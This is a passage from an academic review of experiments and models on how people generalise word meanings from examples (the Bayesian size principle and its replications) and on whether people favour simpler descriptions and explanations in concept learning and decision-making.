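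The result with six examples is the most direct challenge to the size principle. In the earlier example with "dog" and "Dalmatian", the principle implies that six Dalmatians should bring the odds to 512 to 1 in favour of "Dalmatian", leaving a 0.2% chance that a poodle is a fep, but people accepted about half of the comparable objects.

A defender of the size principle could instead drop the assumption of strong sampling. Perhaps people took the flashing pictures for repeated views of one object, or for some other reason did not treat them as independent draws. Three examples would then narrow the word's meaning no more than one would. This could eliminate the effect but not reverse it. Spencer and colleagues add that without independent draws the Bayesian model also predicts fewer choices of subordinate matches, and they found no significant drop.

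Spencer and colleagues think the explanation lies in how people compare pictures. Someone who sees three green peppers together may notice that each has a dark patch near the stem, and then reject peppers without one. Someone who sees them one after another may remember only a general impression of light green, and so accept a yellowish pepper too. They acknowledge that this does not readily explain why people generalise differently when they choose the examples themselves.

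The order of the trials may also have affected the results. Trials with several examples always came before trials with one when the examples appeared one at a time, but either kind could come first when the examples appeared together. Spencer and colleagues ran two supplementary experiments that showed the examples together and put the three-example trials first, and concluded that order was not responsible. Yet acceptance of basic-level matches fell only from 25% to 17% in one and from 16% to 11% in the other, compared with a fall from 48% to 11% in the main experiment.

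### Twelve experiments on timing and order

Lewis and Frank (2018) examined these differences systematically in *Still Suspicious*, using twelve online experiments, ten of them preregistered, with 50 people in each. They varied whether the examples appeared together, which trials came first, whether trials of the same type were grouped in blocks, and whether the single example had the same made-up word as the three similar ones.

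Each number in the table is the effect size d from one experiment. Positive values mean that people interpreted the word more narrowly after three examples than after one.

| Presentation | One-example trials first | Three-example trials first |
|---|---|---|
| Together | 1.27, 1.20, 1.10 | 0.02, −0.02, −0.04 |
| One at a time | 1.43, 1.24, 1.27 | −0.43, −0.30, −0.18 |

Lewis and Frank replicated both earlier findings. Two exact repetitions of Xu and Tenenbaum's procedure gave effects of 1.27 and 1.20, and an exact repetition of the procedure that had reversed the effect gave −0.43. But the effect was just as large with examples shown one at a time, as long as the one-example trials came first. Lewis and Frank then combined their experiments with the seven earlier ones. Across all of them, putting the three-example trials first lowered the effect by 1.44, while showing the examples one at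 a time lowered it by only 0.16, which was not significant. Blocking and the choice of words made no detectable difference either.

Order mattered mainly because it changed how people generalized from a single example. People who saw one green pepper at the start often extended its name to other peppers, but those who had already seen three green peppers did so much less. Lewis and Frank suggest a pragmatic explanation, based on what people think the speaker intends. The experimenters meant each trial to stand alone, but participants may have treated the session as one conversation and the single pepper as a fourth example. In the Dalmatian calculation, the probability that a poodle is a fep falls from 67% after one example to 3% after four.

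This account keeps both the size principle and strong sampling, but rejects the assumption that people start a new sample whenever the experimenter starts a new trial.

The explanation has some gaps. In several of the experiments where people saw three examples first, the lone pepper had a new name, so people should have inferred that the speaker meant something different. But the results were similar when the name stayed the same. Lewis and Frank reply that people may not have paid attention to the names, because nobody tested them on the words and other trials often came between the three-example and one-example trials.

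The reversal is also hard to explain. If four examples are a bigger coincidence than three, people should choose slightly more narrowly on the later, one-example trial, and Lewis and Frank cite the reversal as some support for this. But the lone picture was one of the three that people had already seen. If a repeated object counts as a single draw, as Xu and Tenenbaum assumed in their experiment with children, the evidence is the same on both trials and people's choices should be too. This prediction matches the results when examples were shown together but not when they were shown one at a time. Lewis and Frank suggest, in what they call a highly speculative explanation, that a changing display is harder to follow and makes people less certain, so people fall back on the basic level.

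### One question per person

Giving each person only one trial is the simplest way to prevent trials from affecting each other. Goldberg, Emberson and Treves did this with 511 people in *Experiments test whether sequential vs. simultaneous presentation (1) or identical exemplars (2)…*, an undated report from Princeton. Each person saw one or three pictures of a dog, bird, fish or flower with a made-up name, then picked which of 16 pictures showed other things with that name.

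In the first experiment, with 411 of these people, three examples produced clearly narrower choices than one. Choices were slightly broader when people saw the examples one at a time rather than together, but the difference was not significant. This is good evidence that the narrowing does not depend on seeing the examples side by side. Trial order cannot explain it either, because people had done no earlier trials. Goldberg and colleagues could not replicate the 2011 reversal or work out what had caused it.

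Their second experiment fits the Bayesian account less well. The other 100 people saw the same picture three times in a row, and their choices did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen three different animals. If one object named three times counts as a single draw, these people should have generalised more broadly, as children did in Xu and Tenenbaum's experiment. The wording may explain the discrepancy. In the first experiment, the text above the pictures included the words "three feps", and if it did here too, people may have assumed that there were three animals that looked alike.

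### A separate effect of timing

Spencer and colleagues argued that timing explains the narrowing, and Lewis and Frank tested whether timing changes the size of the narrowing. In *Word learning as category formation*, Caplan (2025) instead used Lewis and Frank's data to ask whether people generalise more broadly overall when pictures appear one at a time.

To remove the influence of earlier trials, he compared only the first block of each session, so people who started with one example were compared with others who started with three. Both the number of examples and their timing had significant effects. On the scale of the regression, the effect of number was about four and a half times as large as that of timing (4.95 against 1.09). Timing did not significantly change the effect of number.

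In the second block neither effect appeared, because people chose narrowly whatever examples they saw. Caplan thinks they had learned which distinctions the task was about. Another possible explanation is that they counted a lone pepper as a fourth example. A researcher could test the two explanations by ending the session with a single example of something new, such as a bird. People should interpret the new word narrowly if they have adapted to the task, but broadly if they are adding up examples of peppers.

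The Bayesian formula gives the same answer for the same examples whatever their timing. But a learner who forgot some of them would generalise more broadly. In the Dalmatian calculation, remembering only two of the three examples raises the probability for a poodle from 11% to 33%. A modest effect of timing therefore shows that the model leaves out memory, but it doesn't refute the size principle.

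### Narrowing without comparing hypotheses

In Caplan's own explanation, the Naïve Generalization Model, the learner builds one meaning from the first thing the word refers to, instead of weighing a set of candidate meanings, and keeps it unless something contradicts it.

The model describes each object as a list of features. When a new word is presented with an object, the model gives each of the object's features a random weight for how noticeable it is. Features typical of the basic level, such as those shared by all dogs, tend to get higher weights. If several examples are visible together, the model adds up the weights each feature receives, to a maximum of 1. It also leaves out any feature that conflicts with one it has already stored, such as "square" when it has stored "round".

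To decide whether the word covers a new object, the model calculates a distance

D(r, t) = Σ max(r_n − t_n, 0)

where r_n is the stored weight of feature n, and t_n is 1 if the new object has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. Missing features add to the distance, but extra ones cost nothing. The model accepts the object if the distance is below a fixed cutoff.

In a small example from Caplan, a Dalmatian has features A, B and C, which the model stores with weights of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3. A poodle has B and C but not A, which could stand for spots. A bee has only C, and a truck has none. The table extends the example to three Dalmatians, assuming that each contributes the same weights.

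| Test object | Distance after one Dalmatian | After three together | After three, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poodle | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bee | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Truck | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the model would accept the poodle after one Dalmatian but reject it after three together, because the weight for spots triples while the weight for B rises only from 0.8 to its maximum of 1. The calculation doesn't use the size of a category or the probability of drawing an example from it.

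If the Dalmatians appear one at a time, the model stores a meaning after the first. The next two fit that meaning, so they increase the model's confidence in it without changing it. The poodle's distance therefore stays at 0.3.

Caplan ran the model with 1,024 combinations of settings. All of them produced narrowing when examples appeared together and broader choices when they appeared one at a time. He then tuned five settings on three of the seven conditions from the 2011 experiments and tested the model on all seven. On average, its predictions were about 5 percentage points from people's choices, and 96% were within one standard deviation of the human average. That is a loose standard, because standard deviations in the critical conditions ranged from 25 to 43 points. The model almost never extended a word to other animals after seeing three breeds of dog together, while people did so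 about 15% of the time.

A more serious problem is that the model was fitted to the 2011 data, in which examples shown one at a time produced no narrowing. The model reproduces this result because it treats three successive Dalmatians much like one. But in Lewis and Frank's data, Caplan himself found no sign that narrowing was weaker when examples appeared one at a time, and Goldberg and colleagues found clear narrowing whether examples appeared together or one at a time. A version that strengthened shared features a little with each new example might do better, but it would need some memory for features that were largely left out of the first impression.

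The model can produce narrowing with a much simpler procedure, so narrowing alone is not evidence that people compare all the hypotheses. This does not show that people use the simpler procedure. It also does not contradict Xu and Tenenbaum's theory as they intended it, because they did not claim that the mind carries out the full calculation.

### A model based on neural activity

Another model that doesn't use probabilities comes from the group behind the 2011 experiments. *Learning Words in Space and Time* (Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues, 2021) presents a dynamic neural field model, which simulates activity spreading across two maps of artificial neurons.

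The first map represents an object's location on the screen and its features. The researchers reduced the features to a position on a single scale, which they derived from Xu and Tenenbaum's similarity tree. Each example creates a peak of activity. Active neurons excite their close neighbours and inhibit those a little farther away, so the peak holds its shape instead of spreading.

The second map links words to positions on the same scale of similarity. Activity from the first map reaches the second as a band, and a test object produces another band. If the two bands overlap enough at the word's place, a new peak forms and the model accepts the object.

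Three Dalmatians shown together create three peaks close to one another. The peaks inhibit and narrow one another, so the band they send to the second map covers Dalmatians but not poodles. A single Dalmatian's peak has no neighbours to narrow it, so it produces a wider band. Dalmatians shown one at a time also produce wide bands, at slightly different points on the scale, and a poodle could overlap with any of them. The model therefore generalises slightly more broadly from three successive examples than from one, as people did in 2011.

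Jenkins and colleagues compared this model with a more flexible version of Xu and Tenenbaum's, which could use either strong or weak sampling. Under weak sampling, extra examples that fit a meaning don't change its probability. The table shows each model's AIC, which rises as its predictions get worse and adds two points for each adjustable parameter, so lower is better. The last column is for a model that predicts 50% for everything.

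| Experiment from 2011 | Bayesian model | Neural field model | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three together | 1,379 | 1,238 | 2,456 |
| Three, one at a time | 1,785 | 1,489 | 2,456 |
| Six, one at a time | 2,519 | 1,639 | 2,456 |

The neural field model scored better each time, although its penalty for parameters was 38 points and the Bayesian model's was only 4. The Bayesian model still scored worse with weak sampling, and it fitted the first two experiments better with strong sampling. On the six-example experiment, it scored worse than a constant guess of 50% because it gave a high probability to people rejecting basic-level matches.

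The penalty may understate how flexible the neural field model is, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of flexibility, as the earlier comparison of distributions showed. Jenkins and colleagues also adjusted 19 parameters by hand, partly guided by the results they wanted to reproduce. The six-example test is stronger evidence because they kept the parameters fixed for it.

All three data sets, however, came from one small study, with separate groups of 19 or 20 people in each experiment. In both experiments with successive examples, the trials with several examples came first, the only order in which Lewis and Frank found a reversal. The comparison did not include the later experiments in which successive examples narrowed people's choices. The neural field model would probably fit those results poorly, for the same reason that it fits the 2011 results well. Its advantage is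 therefore strong evidence against the size principle only if the 2011 results are typical, and the larger samples suggest that they are not.

### Children who know more categories

The same group also tested whether the effect depends on what children already know. A learner can't conclude that "fep" means Dalmatian without a category for Dalmatians, so children who know more about narrow categories should narrow the word's meaning at least as much as other children.

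*When More Evidence Makes Word Learning Less Suspicious* (2011) describes an experiment that reproduced the effect in children and also measured their knowledge of categories. Children who knew more narrowed the word's meaning less. In a second experiment, the researchers emphasised the new words repeatedly, and the effect disappeared in all the children. Jenkins and colleagues say their 2015 article also reports a stronger effect in less knowledgeable children.

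The first result mainly challenges the hypothesis space. Xu and Tenenbaum used the adults' tree of categories for children too. Children may have different trees, and learning more about dogs may strengthen the everyday category as well as the narrow ones. A child who already knows the word "Dalmatian" may also resist a second name for the same dogs. But a model that allows for such differences needs a separate measure of each child's categories, or it could fit almost any result. More knowledge can't always weaken the effect, since adults know more than children and still narrowed the word's meaning strongly in the original experiments.

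The second result is harder to explain by changing the candidate meanings. Repeating a word adds no new objects to the sample, so the three examples should be as suspicious a coincidence as before. Xu and Tenenbaum's experimenter also said the word several times, and they found a strong effect. The difference suggests that children respond to how an adult presents a word as well as to which objects it names.

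### Words that contrast

In most of these experiments, people saw all the examples of a word within seconds. Wang and Trueswell (2019), in *Spotting Dalmatians*, spread them out. Children aged three to five heard new words in separate encounters, each with a simple sentence such as "I see a puziv!" Even when a word had referred only to Dalmatians, the children strongly preferred to take it to mean "dog". They learned the narrow meaning only when they were also learning words that contrasted at that level. In a second experiment with 20 children, some also learned the narrow meaning from the sentence "It's a kind of dog."

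Adults behave similarly. *The Learning of Subordinate Word Meanings* reports that they showed little sign of narrowing a word's meaning after seeing three Dalmatians in separate encounters, and no more sign of it after five.

These findings limit the size principle more than the 2011 reversal does. People seem able to take the number of examples into account when they see the examples within a few seconds, but not when other encounters come between them. Wang and Trueswell suggest that children carry forward a word's meaning rather than the set of things it has named. That would undermine the assumption that learners evaluate every candidate meaning against all the evidence so far, and it fits Caplan's idea that learners keep a single meaning until something contradicts it.

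Simple logic explains the effect of contrast. Suppose "fep" names a Dalmatian, "dax" names a poodle, and the learner assumes that nothing has two names of this kind. "Fep" then can't mean dog, because the poodle would be both a fep and a dax. One example of another word rules out the broad meaning completely, whereas more Dalmatians called "fep" only make it less probable. If "dax" names a bird instead, "fep" can still mean dog. Consistent with this, *The acquisition of subordinate nouns as pragmatic inference* (Choe and Papafragou, 2023) reports in its review of Wang and Trueswell's work that a second word didn't narrow the first word's meaning when it applied to a different basic-level category. A Bayesian model could include this reasoning, but it would have to infer the meanings of several words together, and Xu and Tenenbaum's model handles one word at a time.

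Choe and Papafragou showed that contrast can narrow a word's meaning after a single example. In one experiment, 53 adults learned words such as "mipen" for a red apple. When they also saw a green apple called a "kalmick", their usual preference for the basic-level meaning disappeared. The preference also weakened when the contrasting word came well after the first one.

A further experiment showed that this effect depended on the green apple having a name. This is hard to explain by comparison alone, because a green apple beside a red one draws attention to colour whether or not anyone names it. Choe and Papafragou argue that people use the second name to infer how specific the speaker is being, since someone who calls one apple a mipen and another a kalmick evidently cares about the difference between them.

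## Direct tests of whether people favour short descriptions

Models of scene and word learning combine a preference for simplicity with many other assumptions, so a model's good fit to human behaviour is weak evidence for that preference. Other experiments test the preference more directly. Some vary the complexity of the material and measure how well people learn it. Others measure how strongly people favour the simpler of two explanations when both fit the data.

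### Concepts with short and long formulas

Suppose amoebas differ in three ways. The nucleus can be large or small (a or a′), round or oval (b or b′), and shaded or clear (c or c′), which makes eight kinds of amoeba. A learner has to find out which four of them belong to a certain species. If letters side by side mean "and" and a plus sign means "or", two possible species are

- a′b′c′ + a′b′c + a′bc′ + a′bc
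- a′b′c′ + a′bc + ab′c + abc′

Each list uses twelve letters. The first shrinks to a single letter, a′, because the species consists of all the amoebas with small nuclei. The second covers amoebas with either none or exactly two of the properties large, round and shaded. Its shortest formula still has ten letters:

a(b′c + bc′) + a′(b′c′ + bc)

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a concept's Boolean complexity, the length of its shortest formula, determines how hard the concept is to learn. He started from a 1961 study by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins, who showed that every way of choosing four of eight such objects belongs to one of six logical types. People found type I easiest, then type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI. The two species above are examples of types I and VI.

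| Type | Letters in Feldman's formula | Letters in the shortest formula | Shortest with "exclusive or" | Neighbours in the same species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty exactly. However, he shortened the formulas by factoring and similar techniques, which don't always give the shortest formula. His formula for type III has six letters, but a′c′ + b′c describes the same four amoebas with only four letters. Type III is therefore no more complex than type II, although people found it harder. The shortest formulas still correctly predict that type I is the easiest and type VI the hardest.

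Feldman then tested 215 people on 41 types of concept. They saw all the amoebas on one screen, sorted into examples and non-examples, for 10 to 20 seconds, and then classified them one at a time. Accuracy fell as the formulas got longer. Formula length and one other factor together explained about half of the variation in accuracy.

The other factor was whether the examples or the non-examples formed the smaller group. People did better when there were fewer examples, even though a concept and its opposite have equally long formulas. Feldman used this to reinterpret an old finding that people learn "large and round" more easily than "large or round". Both formulas have two letters, but only one of the four combinations of size and shape fits "large and round", while three fit "large or round".

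A learner who only remembered examples and judged other amoebas by their similarity to them would also struggle with type VI. Changing any one feature of a member turns it into a non-member, so the amoebas most similar to it are all in the other group. The last column of the table shows the average number of a member's three nearest neighbours that are also members. By this measure, types III and IV should be easier than type II, but people found them harder. So similarity alone can't explain the results, at least if the learner gives all three features equal weight.

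### Which operations count as simple

Feldman's formulas use only "and", "or" and "not". If a learner could also use "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), type VI would need only three letters and should be easier than types III and IV, which would still need four and five. But people found type VI the hardest, so they don't seem to have "exclusive or" as a basic operation for the features of amoebas.

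*Quantification and the language of thought* (2009) examines other possible operations, using a concept-learning experiment inspired by the one from 1961. It argues that people generalise over objects, as in "every object is shaded", more readily than over features, as in "the object has some feature in common with that one". A theory in which both operations add the same amount to a description's length would wrongly predict that the two kinds of concept are equally easy to learn.

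Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, point out that modellers usually assume a set of basic operations. Researchers could instead infer the operations from the concepts people find easy, but they would then need new concepts to test independently whether shorter formulas are easier for people.

### Categories on a grid

Feldman's formulas also describe each concept exactly, so his study did not test the trade-off between a short hypothesis and a close fit. In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called Feldman's finding important but asked how far it would extend beyond Boolean concepts. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) addressed both issues by applying a two-part MDL code to continuous features.

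Fourteen people played a video game in which they had to destroy enemy spaceships and land friendly ones. The ships differed in the height of a tube and the radius of a pod, so each ship corresponded to a point in a square. The researchers divided the square into a 4 × 4 grid and chose four of its cells as the category to learn. Each person played twelve five-minute games, each with a different set of cells.

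In the code, a hypothesis consists of up to four rectangles. Rectangles come in ten sizes, each with a probability of 1/10, divided equally among its possible positions. A 2 × 2 block can be in nine positions, so stating one takes log₂ 90, or 6.5 bits. The second part of the code picks out the category's cells within the chosen rectangles. If the category fills the whole block, this adds 1.6 bits, for a total of 8.1 bits.

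Four cells along a diagonal take far more bits to describe. The shortest description states two 2 × 2 blocks (13.0 bits) and then picks out two cells in each (14.3 bits), for a total of 27.3 bits. Stating the four cells as separate 1 × 1 rectangles takes 29.3 bits, so the description is shorter with the looser hypothesis of two blocks.

People did worse when the description was longer. Its length explained 38% of the variation in their scores, which is a strong effect given that players also differed in skill. Fass and Feldman then worked out the best hypothesis at each moment of a game and used it to predict the player's next answer. These predictions were better than chance for all twelve categories but only modestly accurate, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.51.

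Fass and Feldman acknowledge that the choice of language strongly affects description length. Adding an eleventh kind of symbol for the two long diagonals, for example, would let the learner state a diagonal in about 4.5 bits. Their experiment therefore tests MDL and the choice of rectangles together.

### Sorting without a right answer

In both of these studies, the researchers decided which objects belonged together. In *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization*, Pothos and Chater (2002) instead let people sort objects however they liked and tested whether they chose the groups that gave the shortest description.

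Their code describes how similar the items are to one another. Ten items form 45 pairs, which gives 990 questions about which of two pairs is more alike, and answering them takes 990 bits at one bit each. Groups shorten the description because the code treats any two items in the same group as more alike than any two items in different groups. With two groups of five, 20 pairs fall within groups and 25 fall across them, so 20 × 25, or 500, of the answers follow from the grouping. Stating the grouping takes 9 bits, so the net saving is 491 bits. If some of those answers are wrong, correcting them takes extra bits.

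The figure of 990 bits greatly overstates the information in the data, because the answers are not independent. If the 45 distances form a consistent ranking, stating that ranking takes only about 186 bits, and two perfect groups of five save about 33 of those bits. Pothos and Chater knew that their code ignored this redundancy, but argued that this didn't affect which grouping was best for their clearly structured sets.

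The experiments used four sets of ten items. In the first experiment, the items were dots on paper, and people drew curves around those that seemed to belong together. In the second, each dot became a star, and the dot's position determined the star's inner and outer diameters. The third used the same stars but presented them as products that had to fit into shipping boxes. The table shows how many people chose the grouping with the shortest description.

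| Set | Bits saved by the best grouping | Dots (10 people) | Stars (28 people) | Stars to pack (28 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal clusters | 491 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| One big and one small cluster | 495 | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| Three clusters | 383 | 4 | 5 | 17 |
| Little structure | 181 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

People chose the simplest of the 115,975 possible groupings of ten items far more often than random sorting would. But random sorting is a low standard, since anyone who puts similar things together will avoid nearly all of those groupings. With three clusters of stars, the most popular choice was to merge two of them. The packing story led most people to choose the simplest grouping, but it included instructions to keep similar stars together and use few kinds of box, which is close to the trade-off in the code.

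Pothos and Chater also expected some Bayesian clustering methods to find the same groups. The results show that people's groups match those favoured by the code when the clusters are clear, but other ways of grouping similar things could produce the same match.

### Describing pictures aloud

Sun and Firestone (2021), in *Seeing and Speaking*, measured description length literally, by asking people to describe what they saw and counting the words in about 11,000 recordings. One experiment used 160 curved shapes, another 140 arrays of blue dots, and a third 120 short animations of a moving disc. The researchers measured a shape's complexity by how much its internal skeleton branched and bent, an array's by how thoroughly they had shuffled the dots, and an animation's by how often the disc changed direction.

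People tended to give the longest descriptions of pictures of intermediate complexity. Sun and Firestone separately tested the initial rise and later fall in description length as complexity increased. Both were significant for shapes and dots, but only the fall was significant for the moving disc.

People were also more likely to use words such as "random", "irregular" and "crazy" as the pictures became more complex, with correlations of 0.42 for shapes, 0.76 for dots and 0.59 for the disc. This is some evidence that they hadn't just given up on the hardest pictures. Sun and Firestone suggest that people treat very complex pictures as random and discard the details, a process the researchers call lossy compression.

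In a two-part code, a phrase like "a random mix of six blues" is a short hypothesis. The arrays had 36 dots, six of each shade, so specifying one arrangement could take about 81 more bits, but people leave out that detail. Their descriptions seem to follow the length of the hypothesis, L(H), more closely than the total, L(H) + L(D|H). Feldman's participants couldn't leave out the details because they had to classify every amoeba, which may be why their difficulties kept increasing with complexity.

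However, word counts are a rough measure, because they depend on people's patience and on the words English has. In the experiment with shapes, the instructions asked for enough detail to let someone else draw the shape, but people still said less about the most complex ones. Their short descriptions therefore don't show that they thought the missing details were unimportant.

### Occam's razor in a choice between two shapes

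A study of formulas, rectangles or words has to start by choosing a language to describe them in. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, instead derived their measures of complexity from the marginal likelihood, the average fit of a model over all its settings. In preregistered experiments, they gave 202 people a task in which the ideal strength of a preference for simplicity has an exact value.

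On each trial, people saw two black shapes and ten red dots. The instructions compared the shapes to flower beds and the dots to seeds from a single flower. The flower could be anywhere in either bed, and its seeds scattered around it at random. People had to say which bed the flower was in.

Suppose one bed is a single point and the other is a horizontal line one unit long, centred one unit above it. The seeds scatter with a standard deviation of one unit in each direction, and their average position is halfway between the point and the middle of the line. The middle of the line fits the seeds as well as the point does, but the flower could also have been elsewhere on the line, where the fit is worse. Averaged over the line, the probability of the seeds is only 70% of their probability under the point. Both beds were equally probable beforehand, so Bayes' rule favours the point by 1.4 to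 1.

Piasini and colleagues used an approximation that separates the cost of this averaging into four penalties:

ln P(D|M) ≈ ln P(D|θ̂) − (dimensionality + boundary + volume + robustness)

Here θ̂ is the best-fitting position on the shape. Dimensionality penalises a shape with more free parameters, and volume penalises one that covers more distinguishable possibilities, which in this task means a longer line. The boundary penalty applies when the best-fitting position is at the end of a line, because fewer good alternatives are nearby. Robustness depends on which way a curve bends. If it bends away from the data, the fit worsens quickly on either side of the best position, whereas if it bends around the data, many positions fit almost as well.

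Each version of the task used a pair of shapes designed to bring out one penalty, and about 50 people did each version. The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave that penalty relative to distance. A value of 0 means only the distance to the nearest point mattered, and a value of 1 matches an ideal Bayesian observer. The last column comes from a second experiment with 201 other people.

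| Penalty | Shapes | Shape with the larger penalty | Choosing the source | Choosing the nearer shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensionality | Point and line | Line | 4.66 ± 0.96 | 2.29 ± 0.41 |
| Boundary | Horizontal and vertical lines of equal length | Vertical line, when its end is closest to the data | 1.12 ± 0.10 | 0.89 ± 0.10 |
| Volume | Short and long lines | Long line | 0.23 ± 0.12 | 0.19 ± 0.08 |
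| Robustness | Two curves of equal length | Curve that bends away from the data | 2.21 ± 0.12 | 2.27 ± 0.15 |

People favoured the simpler shape in every version, but the strength of the preference varied widely. They gave the boundary penalty about the right weight, overweighted dimensionality and robustness, and largely ignored volume. People whose weights were further from the ideal tended to be less accurate, especially in the dimensionality and robustness versions.

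They are unlikely to have learned these preferences during the session. Using the penalties perfectly would have earned them only about five more correct answers in 500 trials, and they got feedback only after every hundred. But the instructions and a short tutorial might have encouraged Bayesian reasoning, so in the second experiment the researchers just asked people to pick the shape closest to the centre of the dots. The preferences remained even though complexity was irrelevant to this task.

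Random errors in seeing or choosing can't easily explain the preference for the simpler shape. In simulations, errors in perceiving the dots shifted choices towards the more complex shape, and random errors in choosing did not shift them. Piasini and colleagues conclude that people naturally consider all the positions on a shape instead of just the best one.

The results of the second experiment could also have a more visual explanation. People may have judged how close the whole shape was, not only its nearest point. They would then see a line as farther away than a point, and a curve that wraps around the dots as closer than one that bends away. This is also a kind of averaging, but it needn't involve reasoning about hidden causes.

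A reviewer of *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* questioned whether sensitivity to the penalties means that people prefer simpler shapes, and noted that the study used only four pairs of shapes. The researchers replied that they use "preference" to mean a tendency to choose the simpler shape when both are equally far from the data. They added that the boundary and robustness penalties vary from trial to trial even for the same pair, but agreed that a wider range of shapes would be worth testing.

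The researchers also trained artificial neural networks on both tasks. Fifty networks that learned to identify the source of the dots developed preferences for simplicity close to the Bayesian ideal and were more accurate than people. Fifty others that learned to choose the nearer shape showed almost no preference for simplicity. The networks' preferences therefore depended on the task, whereas people behaved much the same in both. But each network trained for a long time on a single task and received correct answers throughout. People had little feedback and a lifetime of experience judging uncertain evidence, so the comparison doesn't show that their preference is innate.

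### Explanations with fewer causes

Simplicity can also affect judgments expressed in words. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) told people about an alien with two symptoms. One disease could have caused both, or two other diseases could have caused one each. The single disease counts as the simpler explanation because it involves fewer unexplained causes.

An explanation with fewer causes often has a shorter description, but not always. If one in eight aliens has each disease, stating that an alien has one particular disease takes 3 bits, and stating that it has two takes 6 bits if the diseases are independent. But if only one in a hundred has the disease that causes both symptoms, stating that an alien has it takes 6.6 bits, so the explanation with two diseases is shorter.

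In the first study, 233 adults rated either how probable or how satisfying the explanations were, on a scale from 0 to 100. They also estimated how common the diseases were (the priors) and how often they would produce both symptoms (the likelihoods). People gave the single disease a higher prior (33% against 23%) and a higher likelihood (81% against 66%), and rated it 36 points higher overall. The difference was still 27 points after a statistical adjustment for the priors and likelihoods.

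In the second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 233 new people the numbers from the first study instead of asking them to estimate them. The table shows the remaining advantage of the simpler explanation after the same kind of adjustment.

| Rating | People estimated the numbers | People received the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| How probable | 28 points | 13 points |
| How satisfying | 28 points | 24 points |

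The advantage of simple explanations in probability fell by half once people had the numbers, which suggests that they had partly relied on simplicity instead of calculating. The advantage in satisfaction hardly changed, so people seem to like simple explanations for other reasons too, perhaps because they are easier to understand or remember.

The remaining 13 points don't necessarily mean that people overrated the probability of the simple explanation. If there are no other explanations, the average priors and likelihoods from the first study imply a probability of about 64% for the single disease and 36% for the pair, a gap of 28 points. The gap in the second study was only 21 points before any adjustment. This is a rough calculation from averages, but it suggests that people may have given the numbers too little weight and partly made up for it by relying on simplicity. The result for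 satisfaction is stronger evidence of an effect beyond probability.

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite studies in which people favoured more complex explanations over simpler ones. Some of these choices may reflect reasonable assumptions about how the causes work, but it is unclear whether all of them do.

### Does formal simplicity make things easier?

Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues that formal simplicity is generally unrelated to what people find easy to learn. Epicycles are the circles upon circles Ptolemy used to describe the motion of the planets. His system was efficient for astronomers who calculated with ruler and compass, even though a system with the sun at the centre may look simpler. Endress argues that what is easy for a learner likewise depends on the learner's mental tools.

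One of his examples comes from perception. People notice that a figure is symmetrical more easily than they notice a shape repeated side by side. Yet making the symmetrical figure takes an extra step, because one copy has to be reversed.

Other examples show that the same pattern can be easy to learn in one setting and hard in another. Animals easily learn to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but find it difficult or impossible to associate a taste with pain. All three are simple associations, so they should be equally complex by a formal measure. Adults can learn a repetition pattern in vowels but often fail to learn it in consonants, while rats learn it equally well in both. Adults can also learn repetition patterns in categories of meaning, such as animals and clothes, but not in nouns and verbs.

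These findings are a serious problem for any theory that uses one measure of complexity for all materials. Endress concludes that a useful measure of simplicity must start from the operations that learners really have. A defender of simplicity could say that the visual system has a short code for reflection, or that animals have a high prior for links between taste and sickness, but they would then largely be agreeing with Endress. We do not yet know how much description length can still predict once the learners' operations are known.

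Feldman's results suggest that formal complexity can predict quite a lot about learning, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the two are generally unrelated. Feldman compared different patterns in the same material, whereas Endress's strongest examples compare the same pattern in different materials. He also assigned the physical features of the amoebas to the letters at random, so no concept had a consistent advantage from easier features. Differences between materials therefore can't explain why accuracy fell as formulas got longer. However, the case of "exclusive or" supports Endress's view that the basic operations matter.

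Endress also claims that people prefer simpler explanations only when these are easier to process. The ratings of satisfaction fit this claim, although Vrantsidis and Lombrozo did not measure ease of processing. Piasini and colleagues considered a similar explanation for why dimensionality had about twenty times as much influence as volume, relative to the ideal. People can see at a glance that a line has more possible positions than a point, while working out a model's volume usually requires adding up all its possibilities. But they told a reviewer that volume in this task depends only on the length of the line, which is also easy to see. Ease of calculation therefore doesn't fully explain which kinds of simplicity people favour.

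## What a good fit to a Bayesian model shows

The models of scenes, objects and words all use Bayes' rule and predict much of what people do. But a preference for simple hypotheses is only one possible reason for this match, so it matters which part of each model produces it.

### Simplicity priors and other sources of preference

One way to test whether a model's main prediction depends on a simplicity prior is to give all the competing hypotheses the same prior probability. If the model still makes the prediction, the simplicity prior isn't responsible for it.

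| What people judge | What mainly produces the prediction | What it favours | Does the prediction survive equal priors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of shapes in scenes | Marginal likelihood | Inventories without needless chunks | Yes |
| Parts of objects | Charge for each stored feature | Few features | No |
| Meanings of words | Size principle | Narrow meanings | Yes |
| Species of amoeba | Length of the formula | Short formulas | No |
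| Which flower bed the seeds came from | Marginal likelihood | Less flexible shapes | Yes |

Suppose "dog" and "Dalmatian" start out as equally probable meanings of "fep", and there are still four times as many dogs as Dalmatians. The probability that a poodle is a fep is then 20% after one Dalmatian example and 1.5% after three. The size principle produces this narrowing by itself, and it favours narrower meanings whether or not they are simpler. In Xu and Tenenbaum's tree, "dogs" has a shorter code than some of the narrower clusters inside it, so the prior favours "dogs" over those clusters and the size principle has to outweigh it.

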